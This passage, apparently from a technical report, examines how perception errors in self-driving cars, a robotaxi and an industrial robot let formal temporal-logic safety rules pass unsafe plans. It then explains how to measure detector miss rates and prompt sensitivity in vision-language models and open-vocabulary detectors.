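An earlier prediction would have made a large difference. Braking within Uber's limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 m to stop, ignoring any brake delay. When the software first predicted that the "vehicle" would continue along the left lane, the car was still 74 m from the point of impact.

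The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause, rather than the misclassification. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also disabled a backup that might have compensated for the wrong classification, by setting up the car so that Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever the self-driving system was on. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

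Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and drove off. The collision threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Then it started again and dragged her about 6 m along the road.

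In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise had hired both firms, and Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, later combined the timelines from the report and the analysis and drew safety lessons, which the investigators had excluded from their scope. In the table, zero is the moment the taxi first touched the pedestrian.

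| Seconds | In the street | In the taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | the Nissan hits the pedestrian | pedestrian tracked, not predicted to enter the taxi's path |
| −0.78 | she lands in the taxi's lane | classification and tracking intermittent |
| −0.25 | she is directly in front of the taxi | occupied space ahead, commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | the front bumper hits her | collision on the side |
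| 1.78 | the taxi stops with her underneath | not yet at an acceptable stopping place |
| 1.83 | the taxi moves off and drags her | pulling over after a side collision |
| 3.8 | her body resists the taxi's motion | traction-control event |
| 5.8 | the taxi is still dragging her | mismatch in wheel rotation, command to stop |
| 8.8 | the taxi comes to rest | no person classified or tracked under the taxi |

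The dragging resulted from an error about where the taxi had hit the pedestrian. The taxi's sensors detected the collision, and its software worked out which side had been hit from where the object had been just before. But the pedestrian was so close to the front of the taxi that its bodywork hid most of her from the laser scanners. They could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact.

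After a frontal collision with a person, the Cruise taxi should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. For the supposed side collision, the software selected a milder response, in which the taxi moves to the edge of the outermost lane before it stops. The move is meant to be safe, since a car stopped in traffic is a hazard to others. Engineers call the resulting state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stopped condition, and the remaining risk need not be minimal.

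The edge of the outermost lane was also labelled incorrectly on the map, and the software did not accept the taxi's position there as a place to stop. The taxi was already in that lane when it first stopped and had no need to move, but it drove off about a twentieth of a second later. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the taxi was already pulling over.

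Exponent concluded that inconsistent classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to the taxi's response after the collision, because the software treated any object that was not a vehicle like a person. The taxi could therefore have responded in the same wrong way even with a perfect classifier, if it had still misjudged the pedestrian's position.

With front meaning "the collision was at the front", the two responses can be written as

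□(collision ∧ front → X stay) ∧ □(collision ∧ ¬front → X pull_over)

The software set the proposition *front* to false when it was true. A check of the plan to pull over would still have passed, because the first rule did not apply when its condition was false, and the plan did what the second rule required. *Front* has mixed polarity here, so neither value is a cautious default. If the software wrongly reports a frontal collision, the taxi stays in traffic when it should pull over.

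The map error is less obvious. Suppose a rule says that after a side collision the taxi must eventually be at an acceptable stopping place, ◇acceptable. By the polarity procedure, only a false positive is dangerous, since it would let the taxi stop too early. In San Francisco the error was a false negative, which can't hide a violation of this rule, and yet it helped to cause the dragging. What was missing from the list was a rule against moving with somebody under the vehicle:

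□(moving → ¬under(person))

With this rule added, the dangerous error for under(person) is a false negative. But the rule alone would not have saved the pedestrian, because the software neither classified nor tracked her after the impact. A lookup under the closed-world assumption would have returned "false", and the plan to pull over would have passed again.

The taxi had plenty of other evidence of the pedestrian. Its left wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs without classifying them. The software had also tracked her as a pedestrian until the Nissan hit her. Koopman argues that, given this history, the taxi should have needed at least approval from the remote staff before it moved again. In the rule, under(person) would then count as true after such a collision until somebody had looked. Exponent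 wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

The taxi finally stopped because its software treated the mismatch in the rotation of its wheels as a technical malfunction. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 m.

It is disputed whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented any contact. It also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her two seconds earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile. Koopman puts more weight on the first, and points out that the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian had been consistent with a collision since 4.8 seconds before the taxi's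 impact. The software checked whether either path would cross the taxi's own, but not whether a collision between the two might send someone into its lane. Accurate labels for the current scene would not have been enough to prevent this failure of prediction.

### Goseong, 2023

People often cite the third accident as an example of a robot that mistook a man for a box. The published accounts are consistent on the following facts. On 7 November 2023, a robot arm that lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets crushed a man in his forties against a conveyor belt at a packaging plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a robotics company and was checking the machine. He died of injuries to his head and chest.

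The explanation that the robot mistook the man for a box comes from the first day of reporting, when The Korea Times (2023) repeated a Yonhap news agency report, citing police, that the robot "appears to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box". The Asia Business Daily soon presented this presumption as fact in its headline, *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*.

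A day later the police gave a different account. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the local police station, described the robot as a machine that simply picked up boxes and put them on pallets, without advanced artificial intelligence. A second officer, speaking anonymously, denied that it had confused a human with a box. He said that its sensors were designed to identify boxes, and that security footage suggested the man had been carrying a box when he came close to the robot, which had probably set it off. Police also said that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine, Kim reported for the Associated Press in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*.

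The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death after confusing him with box* reported that sensor problems had delayed a test planned for 6 November by two days, which would have moved it to the day after the accident. This doesn't establish what the sensor detected when the arm moved. All of these sources are early press accounts, and none contains a technical analysis like those for the two cars.

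The two explanations would call for different repairs. Let box_ready mean that a box is in position for the arm to pick up, and let the rule be

□(grip → box_ready)

If the first version is right, box_ready was a false positive caused by the man's body, and a better sensor might have prevented his death. If the unnamed officer is right, the sensor correctly detected a box that somebody was holding. Whether box_ready was then false depends on how its designer defined "in position". If any box within the sensor's range counted, every label in the formula was correct.

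The plan would have passed a check in either case, because the arm moved only when the sensor reported a box. The rule contains no proposition about people. Adding ¬person_in_reach to its right-hand side would forbid gripping while someone is within reach, but a sensor that identifies only boxes can't supply that proposition's value.

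## Measuring how often a predicate is wrong

As with box_ready in Goseong, nobody can say whether a predicate is wrong until the engineer has written down what makes it true. A test also needs enough scenes to support the engineer's claim, and somebody has to establish their true labels without relying on the robot.

### Writing down the truth condition

For near(person), "at most 1.5 m" doesn't specify which two points to measure between. The middle of the robot's base may be 1.6 m from a person while the knife in its outstretched arm is only 0.8 m away. The definition also has to settle borderline cases, such as whether a person behind a glass door counts, or a hand inside the 1.5 m zone when the rest of the body is outside it. Writing the answers down before the test matters more than which answers are chosen, because without written rules two people will label the same scene differently.

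*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines the predicate under(a, b) as true when on(a, b) is false and the bounding boxes of a and b (the box-shaped regions that enclose them) overlap. Anyone who calculates this will get the same result. The definition doesn't quite match the English word, since a parcel pushed against the side of a rack might satisfy it. It also makes one predicate depend on another, so if the software wrongly reports on(a, b) as false, it may then wrongly report under(a, b) as true.

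A condition can be precise and still describe the wrong thing. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to invent predicates for robot arms and write a short definition of each. GPT-5 defined gripper_empty as "the robot's gripper is visually not holding any object". If the gripper is holding a small knife but hides it from the camera, gripper_empty is arguably true under this definition, and a test would count the label as correct. The proposition people_observed in *VASO* has the same weakness. For a safety rule, the condition should describe the state of the world rather than what the camera can see.

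If the engineer can measure distances only to within 5 cm, the true label is uncertain for a person measured at 1.48 m, close to the 1.5 m threshold. Such scenes belong in the test, with their distances recorded and their results listed separately. People do stand at about this distance from robots, so leaving these scenes out would make the detector look better than it is.

### Why accuracy is not enough

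Suppose near(person) is true in 2% of the frames from the kitchen robot's camera. A program that always answers "false" would be 98% accurate but would miss every person. The table compares it with a hypothetical detector on 10,000 frames, of which 200 show a person within 1.5 m.

| | Missed, of 200 | False alarms, of 9,800 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 200 | 0 | 98% |
| Detector | 10 | 290 | 97% |

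The detector is less accurate and far safer. Two separate rates show why:

- false-negative rate = missed positive cases ÷ all positive cases
- false-positive rate = false alarms ÷ all negative cases

The detector has a false-negative rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 3%. For the program that always answers "false", the rates are 100% and 0%. If π is the share of frames in which the proposition is true, then

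accuracy = π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)(1 − FPR)

where FNR and FPR are the two rates. With π = 0.02, even a detector that misses everybody loses only two percentage points of accuracy. For the knife rule, the false-negative rate is the one that bears on safety.

Both rates depend on how readily the software answers "true". *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a way to get a probability from a VLM instead of a yes or no. The software reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "true" and "false" as its next word, and divides the first by their sum. An engineer could then set the software to report near(person) as true when the probability reaches 10% rather than 50%. Changing this threshold changes both rates, so they mean little unless the threshold is reported with them. The engineer should also choose the threshold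 using different scenes from those in the test, or the test will understate the errors.

### ViPlan

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tests how well VLMs supply truth values to a planner. The benchmark has two domains with 75 tasks each, split equally into simple, medium and hard.

In the Blocksworld domain, coloured blocks stand in columns, and the task is to rearrange them by moving one top block at a time. The image shows everything relevant to the task. A hard task has six blocks and takes 8 to 15 moves. In the household domain, a simulated Fetch robot with one arm and a wheeled base sorts books, packs food or puts toys away. The robot sees only part of its surroundings from any position.

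At the start of a task, the VLM answers a yes-or-no question about every combination of predicate and objects. A template turns holding(bowl) into "Is the agent holding a bowl?" A conventional planner treats the answers as the state of the world and computes a plan. The VLM then answers questions about each action's preconditions before the action and about its effects afterwards. If an answer doesn't match the plan, the system checks the whole state again and makes a new plan. For comparison, the same VLMs chose actions directly from the images, without a planner.

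The researchers screened 21 open models and ran the full benchmark on the best five. They also tested three OpenAI models for reference, the newest being GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The table shows the average share of tasks that the five open models solved.

| | Blocksworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| VLM answers questions for a planning program | 46% | 5% |
| VLM chooses the actions itself | 9% | 34% |

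The accuracy of individual predicates explains much of the contrast. In Blocksworld, the stronger models were almost perfect on "left of", "right of" and "on", but worse on "clear", which is true of a block with nothing on top of it. In the household, "next to", "open" and "reachable" stayed below 90% accuracy even for the strongest models, while "holding" and "inside" did better. Merler and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to ambiguity, since deciding whether one thing is next to another takes some interpretation.

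The predicate "reachable" shows how a definition can produce errors. In the planning model, when the robot drives to an object, all other objects become unreachable, except for the contents of an open container. Because the question given to the VLM doesn't include this convention, a VLM that sees two cups side by side could reasonably answer that both are within reach, which would conflict with the planning model.

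High accuracy did not guarantee success on the hard tasks. In these results, the models answered without writing out their reasoning first, and asking for reasoning brought no consistent improvement. Each domain has 25 hard tasks, so one task changes a domain's success rate by 4 percentage points.

| Model | Blocksworld: answers correct | Blocksworld: tasks solved | Household: answers correct | Household: tasks solved |
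|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 98% | 60% | 46% | 0% |
| InternVL3 78B | 98% | 56% | 65% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 96% | 0% | 66% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 97% | 4% | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 0% | 75% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 48% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 36% | 82% | 0% |

These accuracies should be compared with a baseline of always answering "no", which would be at least 71% accurate. For six blocks and four columns, there are 84 possible statements about pairs of different blocks, pairs of different columns, blocks in columns and clear blocks, and at most 24 of them can be true at once.

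Merler and colleagues measured accuracy separately for questions whose true answer was "yes" and those whose true answer was "no". They left the figures out of the paper, but report that DeepSeek-VL2 tended always to answer "no", while Molmo and the AyaVision models had a strong bias towards "yes". DeepSeek-VL2 still answered 75% of the hard household questions correctly, against 46% for InternVL3.5 38B, the best open model overall, although the models faced different questions because each model's answers affect what happens next. In a kitchen, a model that leans towards "no" would tend to miss people, and its overall accuracy would do little to reveal this, so an engineer would most need the separate figures for "yes" and "no" questions.

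### What the household tasks leave out

The household tests made perception easier than it would be in a home. The VLM answered questions only about predicates visible from the robot's current position. For each of the others, the software used the true value from the simulator, or kept the earlier value if the current action did not affect it. The software also drew labelled boxes around objects that looked identical. Merler and colleagues supplied this information because searching for every object would have taken a lot of exploration, and they gave equivalent information to the VLMs that planned directly. The 5% was therefore measured with help that a robot in the kitchen would not have, since no simulator would supply the true value of near(person) for the person behind the fridge door.

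*ViPlan* measures whether the robot finishes its task, not whether anyone gets hurt, and none of the six household predicates is about people. If the VLM wrongly decides that a precondition doesn't hold, the planner can reach a dead end, and the robot fails without doing any damage. If the VLM wrongly decides that a precondition holds, the robot attempts an impossible action. The simulator rejects the action and leaves the scene unchanged, but a real robot might push a glass against a closed cabinet door.

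A model can also solve tasks without any perception. The researchers reran InternVL3.5 38B with every image replaced by a blank one. When it chose the actions itself, it solved 24% of the household tasks, the same share as with the real images. It could still use the written goal, the list of past actions and the information about unseen objects. When it instead answered questions for the planning program, it solved none. An engineer who looked only at the direct planner's task success could have concluded that its vision was working.

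### GPT-5 on real robot arms

The figures in *SkillWrapper* come from two physical robots. A Franka arm picked up objects, poured from a teapot and wiped plates, and a robot with two Kuka arms used a knife to spread peanut butter on bread. GPT-5 judged each predicate from camera images, and Yang and colleagues checked the answers by hand. They counted a predicate as correct in an image only if GPT-5 judged it correctly for every object it could apply to.

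Average accuracy was 86.7% on the Franka and 98.5% on the Kuka arms, but some predicates scored much lower. On the Franka, four of the six predicates scored 100%, and the other two, "holding" and "gripper_empty", scored 60% and caused all the planning failures. The researchers traced the errors to one object, a sponge, whose colour may have been too close to the background. On the Kuka arms, most of the planning failures came from "coated", which is true when the knife has peanut butter on it. Its accuracy was 88.3%.

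The report of these tests does not separate false negatives from false positives. In one of its example images, the Franka is holding the sponge, but GPT-5 labels holding(sponge) as false. False negatives are the dangerous errors for the knife rule, and a knife that blended into the worktop could cause the same error with worse results. A builder doesn't have to rely on the camera for this predicate, because the distance between the gripper's fingers is often better evidence that it is holding something.

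Yang and colleagues also varied the conditions. The table lists the predicates that scored below 100%.

| Robot and condition | Accuracy below 100% |
|---|---|
| Franka, closer viewpoint | none |
| Franka, farther viewpoint | gripper_empty 80%, holding 80%, mug_full 90% |
| Franka, new objects of the same kinds | gripper_empty 90%, holding 90%, stacked_on 73.3% |
| Kuka arms, without heavy shadow | none |
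| Kuka arms, heavy shadow | InRightGripper 80%, RightGripperEmpty 80%, InContainer 73.3%, SpreadOn 86.7% |

The model can label stacked_on incorrectly because it mistakes a small plate for a saucer, not because it misjudges the relation. The samples show that conditions matter, but five arrangements for each viewpoint and each lighting condition are too few to establish how much.

Results for individual predicates are harder to find for models released in 2026. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Mistral Small turn images into symbolic descriptions. All three listed the objects in a scene very reliably, but predicates were "substantially harder" because the model has to work out how the objects relate to each other. This matches the pattern in *ViPlan*, so newer models have probably not removed the problem, even if they have reduced it.

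*SYMBOLIZER* scores predicates by F1, a measure that combines correct positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

Under F1, a program that always answers "false" scores zero, which avoids the worst fault of accuracy. But F1 weights misses and false alarms equally. On 100 positive cases, a detector with 10 misses and no false alarms scores 0.95, and so does one with no misses and 11 false alarms. In a kitchen with knives, only the second would be acceptable, because a missed hazard could injure someone.

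### 120 answers in a row

A *ViPlan* task can require up to 120 correct answers, and one wrong answer can spoil the plan. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all 120 are correct with probability p¹²⁰.

| Accuracy of one answer | Probability that all 120 are correct |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.000003 |
| 98% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.30 |
| 99.9% | 0.89 |

A model that is 99% accurate on each answer would make an average of 1.2 errors in a 120-answer task. To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, it would need to be about 99.992% accurate on each answer.

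The formula is a useful warning, but it doesn't predict the benchmark's results well. At 98% accuracy it predicts a 9% success rate, while the four models with that accuracy solved between 36% and 60% of the hard Blocksworld tasks. Many tasks need fewer than 120 answers, and the system can sometimes recover from an error by planning again. Some errors also have no effect. For example, the models had to answer questions about which column was left or right of another, but the rule for moving blocks never uses those answers.

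A safety rule may depend on far fewer than 120 answers. In the four-step kitchen plan, near(person) matters at only two steps. Counting every label in the plan would overstate the risk, and averaging over them all could hide it.

Independence is a convenient assumption that has not been established. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* assumes that predicates are conditionally independent, apart from constraints such as two predicates never being true together. In *SkillWrapper*, holding and gripper_empty failed at almost the same time, since they describe the same gripper. If all 120 answers were right or wrong together, a model with 99% accuracy would complete 99% of tasks without an error, compared with 30% if errors were independent. In the other 1%, every answer would be wrong, so there would be no correct answers to reveal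 the errors, and this can change the chance that a plan breaks its rule.

Correlation also limits what a robot gains by asking again. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) describes a system that asks a VLM each question in five wordings, with the same image, and takes the majority answer. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if a fridge door hides the person, all five answers will probably be wrong. The system therefore also asks the VLM whether the view is good enough to accept the answer, and looks for another viewpoint if it isn't. This second question helps more than a sixth wording would when a person is hidden, although the same model answers it.

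### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a test contains n independent positive cases, scenes in which a person really is within 1.5 m, and the detector misses none of them. This does not show that it never misses. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of a test without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

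The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. A detector with a miss rate above the bound would have missed at least one person in more than 95% of such tests.

| Positive cases, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A detector that misses almost half of all people could still answer correctly five times out of five, which a table would show as 100%. Bounding the miss rate at 0.001 takes about 3,000 cases with no misses. Even that rate may be too high for a home. If the robot carries a knife past someone three times a day, and each encounter depends on one answer, a miss rate of 0.001 means about one missed person a year.

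Engineers calculate the false-negative rate from positive cases alone. If near(person) is true in 2% of frames, they would have to label about 150,000 randomly chosen frames to find 3,000 positive ones. Staging scenes with people near the robot is quicker, and the added cases don't distort the rate provided that they resemble the situations the robot will meet. The false-positive rate needs its own set of negative cases, including objects that could be mistaken for people, such as coats on chairs.

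One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the engineer would need roughly 4,700 cases to claim 0.001. The calculation assumes that the engineer fixed the number of scenes in advance, rather than adding more until the result looked good enough. After repairing the detector, the engineer needs new scenes, because the old ones guided the repair.

The reference labels must be more accurate than the detector. If human labellers mislabel one image in 200, their labels cannot establish a miss rate of one in 1,000. For distance, a tape measure or a motion-capture system is more reliable than a person's estimate from a photograph.

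### Frames are not separate cases

For most purposes, a recording of one person standing beside the robot is one case, because the frames share the same person, clothes, posture, background and light. A detector that recognises her in one frame will probably recognise her in the next, and one that fails because her apron matches the wall may fail in every frame. At 30 frames a second, a 100-second recording contains 3,000 frames. If the detector finds her in all of them, the formula for independent cases seems to give a bound of 0.1%, but it does not apply because the frames are not independent.

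The theoretical part of *SkillWrapper*, which is about learning models of a robot's skills, contains a result that makes this precise. Take K recordings with n observations each, and keep only observations k steps apart, which leaves m = ⌊n/k⌋ per recording. Let β(k) measure how much observations still depend on each other at that distance. If a fixed model has an average error rate above ε, the probability that it makes no error in any recording is at most

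e^(−Kmε) + K(m − 1)β(k)

A smaller k gives more observations, but the second term grows if those observations are still dependent. With k = n, each recording counts as one observation, m is 1, and the second term disappears. Setting e^(−Kε) to 0.05 gives ε ≈ 3/K, which is the earlier bound with the number of recordings in place of the number of frames. If the apron affects a whole recording, a smaller k doesn't help, because the frames remain dependent throughout.

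Separate recordings can be related too. Three thousand scenes with the same six colleagues in one laboratory contain only six people and one room. The engineer should test with many people in several homes and report both numbers. Frames from one recording should never appear in both the tuning data and the test data.

### Results for each condition

An average miss rate depends on the mix of scenes in the test, so it may not hold in another home, where the mix is different. People near a robot may crouch to reach a low cupboard, sit in a wheelchair, lie on the floor or stand half hidden by a door. At very short range, the sensors may detect only a leg, as in the Cruise accident. A test should therefore report separate results for different distances, levels of occlusion (how much of the person is hidden), postures and lighting conditions. The following invented example for near(person) assumes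 independent cases.

| Condition | Positive cases | Missed | Miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, fully visible, daylight | 600 | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| Sitting at a table, lamplight | 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Crouching, half hidden by a door | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 15% |
| All | 960 | 5 | 0.5% | – |

For a household with a toddler and a knife drawer beside the fridge, the third row matters more than the average error rate of 0.5%.

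Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. Three distances, three degrees of occlusion, four postures and three lighting conditions make 108 combinations. At 3,000 cases per combination, the test would need 324,000 cases. At 30 per combination it would need only 3,240, but the upper bound on the error rate for any one combination would be at least 9.5%. Since each 95% bound can fail 5% of the time, about five of the 108 bounds could also be too low.

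The formula and the plan can help the engineer decide where to focus testing. For the knife rule, most of the positive cases should come from the counter, the drawer and the route between them, where the robot may be holding the knife. The engineer should mark untested combinations as such in the results, because a blank row is easy to mistake for a row without misses.

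## Testing open-vocabulary detection of people and hazards

With an open-vocabulary detector, the engineer types the name of whatever the robot should look for. Changing "person" to "human" can change the label for the same image. A test of near(person) can therefore cover every posture and lighting condition and still be incomplete if it uses only one wording of the prompt.

### From a prompt to a score

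Such a detector has two encoders, neural networks that turn their input into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The text encoder turns the prompt into a vector t. The image encoder produces a vector vⱼ and a box for each of many candidate regions in the picture. Training has taught the encoders to give similar vectors to a region and a phrase that describes it. In OWL-ViT, a Google detector from 2022, the score of region j is roughly

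sⱼ = σ(a · cos(vⱼ, t) + b)

Here cos(vⱼ, t) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The network also supplies a and b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Other detectors, such as Grounding DINO, combine text and image earlier but also give each box a score, which the software compares with its threshold.

An open-vocabulary detector's score measures how well an image region matches a phrase. It can change with the wording of the prompt, so it isn't the probability that the object is there. In an example from *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026), OWL-ViT proposed the same box for "human" and "person" in a photograph of somebody at a food truck, but scored it 0.087 for "human" and 0.199 for "person". With a threshold of 0.10, the detector would find the person only when prompted with "person".

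To estimate how often boxes with scores near 0.2 are correct, an engineer can collect many of them and count the correct ones. The result holds only for that detector, prompt and mix of scenes. *DASH* (2025), which looks for objects that VLMs wrongly report, used the highest box score from OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT, as the probability that an image contains an object. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found pots and taps in plain view that the detector had missed.

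### A knife called a spatula

If the kitchen robot picks up a bread knife and its software labels it "spatula", Holding(knife) evaluates to false, and the rule lets the robot drive up to anyone. This is a false negative, which is the dangerous kind of error for this proposition.

The way the software uses the detector's scores can make this error more likely. One common method gives the detector a list of names and labels each box with the name that scores highest. Suppose a knife in the gripper scores 0.31 for "spatula" and 0.27 for "knife" (invented numbers). This method labels it a spatula. If the software instead compares the "knife" score with a separate threshold, such as 0.10, it reports a knife. The robot will then sometimes keep a real spatula away from people, but that is a minor problem.

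*T-Rex-Omni* (2025) says that detectors prompted with text have trouble telling visually similar categories apart, such as dogs and muffins. It says that detectors prompted with pictures also confuse lookalikes if they use only positive examples, so it adds negative ones. For a detector looking for knives in a kitchen, these would be pictures of spatulas. An engineer would still need to test a particular detector to find out how often it confuses the household's own knives and spatulas.

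Until somebody has tested a broad prompt such as "sharp object", it is better to prompt for knives, scissors and peelers separately. When Thakur and Singhal replaced class names with broader terms, such as "vehicle" for bicycles, OWLv2's average precision fell from 79 to 30. (Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and combines misses and false alarms over all thresholds.) But the drop doesn't prove that detectors handle broad terms badly, because the scoring counted a correctly detected bus as an error when the target was a bicycle.

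### A box for something that isn't there

An open-vocabulary detector finds a highest-scoring region in every image, even when the object isn't there, so it can report the object as absent only if that score falls below a threshold. Thakur and Singhal ran OWL-ViT on 100 photographs and asked only for classes missing from each photograph's labels. At a threshold of 0.10, 649 of 17,947 queries, or 3.6%, returned at least one box. At that rate, a robot that checks every image for 20 absent hazards would falsely detect an average of 0.72 per image. The wording of the query also affected the result. For 176 of 2,799 image-class pairs, some wordings returned a box and others didn't.

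Falsely detecting a knife or person only delays the robot, but a false detection is dangerous when a rule requires the object to be present. For example, if the robot may turn on the stove only when a fire extinguisher is within reach, a detector that mistakes a red thermos flask for an extinguisher could let the robot turn on the stove without one nearby.

### "A cup that is not empty"

Suppose the household relaxes its rule and lets the robot carry a knife near people if the knife is in a sheath:

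□(¬holding(knife) ∨ sheathed(knife) ∨ ¬near(person))

Sheathed(knife) appears unnegated in the rule's exception, so a false positive is dangerous. If the engineer sets its value by prompting the detector with "knife in a sheath", and the detector responds mainly to the word "knife", it will also draw a box around a bare knife. The exception will then apply to all knives, whether or not they are sheathed.

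*Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) reports that current detectors match single words rather than whole captions, and that long descriptions often produce false boxes for individual words. *What "Not" to Detect* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard models return the same detections for "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard". The paper gives two causes. Training captions rarely contain negation, and negation words make up only 0.04% of one widely used set. The software also splits "not lying" into separate pieces and gives "not" so little weight that the phrase ends up close to "lying".

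Grounding DINO had a false-positive rate of 63.2% on the negation part of the OVDEval benchmark, meaning it failed to reject that share of the descriptions that matched nothing. Kang and colleagues built a set of 91,110 captions rich in negation and fine-tuned the detector on it, changing less than 0.1% of its parameters. They also merged each negation with the phrase it belongs to and doubled its weight. The rate fell to 44.1%, which is a large improvement, but the detector is still unfit to supply the predicate sheathed(knife).

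An engineer can avoid much of the problem by keeping negation out of the prompt, since LTL has a negation of its own that the checker evaluates exactly. Take the rule "never hold a cup that is not empty above the laptop". The detector looks for "cup", a separate test decides empty(cup), and the formula contains ¬empty(cup):

□(holding(cup) ∧ ¬empty(cup) → ¬above(laptop))

A separate test of whether the cup is empty could query a VLM or, better, weigh the cup in the gripper. Moving the formula's negations inwards leaves empty(cup) unnegated, so the predicate's dangerous error is calling a full cup empty.

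### "Blade" in the rule, "box cutter" in the map

A rule may forbid carrying a blade near a person while the map stores the tool in the gripper as "box cutter". An exact-word lookup finds no blade, so the closed-world assumption makes holding(blade) false and the plan passes the check, even though the detector named the tool correctly.

The usual remedy is to compare the vectors of the two phrases. *Lang2LTL-2* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a navigation system on maps of four cities. With nine landmarks on the map, the best match was correct 99.7% of the time. With 175, this fell to 78.4% because more landmarks resembled each other, but the correct one was still among the ten best matches 99.98% of the time. A kitchen can easily contain 175 objects. A robot enforcing a hazard rule can apply it to all ten matches and keep a few harmless tools away from people. But a similarity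 search returns matches even if the map contains no blade. A written table that lists "box cutter" under "blade" is less flexible but much easier to inspect.

The words in the rule can also differ from those that work best with the detector. Thakur and Singhal tested four detectors on 800 photographs covering 30 everyday classes, using about six prompts per class that were meant to be equivalent.

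| Detector | Average precision, mean over wordings | Gap between best and worst wording | Labelled objects found, threshold 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Tiny) | 75.2 | 23.4 | 93.9% |
| OWL-ViT | 62.6 | 19.8 | 86.5% |
| OWLv2 | 78.7 | 5.3 | 94.1% |
| YOLO-World-v2 | 75.8 | 6.6 | 87.8% |

Grounding DINO and YOLO-World-v2 have nearly the same mean, but the choice of words affects Grounding DINO far more. For the class "person", with 1,952 people in 481 photographs, the gap in average precision between wordings was 38.4 points for Grounding DINO and 12.3 for YOLO-World-v2. A gap this large for people is reason enough to test every wording, even though a gap in average precision is not a difference in miss rates.

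Advice about good prompts doesn't carry over from one detector to another. On a second set of photographs, adding "a photo of a" before the class name lowered Grounding DINO's average precision from 62 to 35 but raised OWL-ViT's from 39 to 44. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) also found that every model it tested depended strongly on the prompt, even among generic prompts with similar meanings.

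People don't always agree on what counts as a synonym either. In Thakur and Singhal's study, two raters judged whether the 313 prompts meant to be equivalent did match in meaning. They agreed on 70.6% of them, about what chance would produce given how often each rater chose each answer.

### LIMP

*Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) describes LIMP, a system that turns spoken-style instructions into temporal logic and then searches for the objects they mention. Before this search, the robot has driven through the building with a colour and depth camera and made a 3D map without object names.

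| Step | Method | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the instruction | GPT-4 writes an LTL formula | the user confirms an English version |
| Find the objects | OWL-ViT draws boxes in the stored images, a second model outlines the objects, and the software places them on the map | the user can inspect the map |
| Select the ones described | geometric tests such as "next to" and "in front of" | the user can inspect the map |
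| Plan | an automaton and a path planner | correct by construction |

A plan is "correct by construction" when the method used to build it guarantees that it satisfies the formula. The guarantee covers only this last step and takes the formula and the map as given. Quartey and colleagues identify misclassification by the detector as the main source of error in finding the objects.

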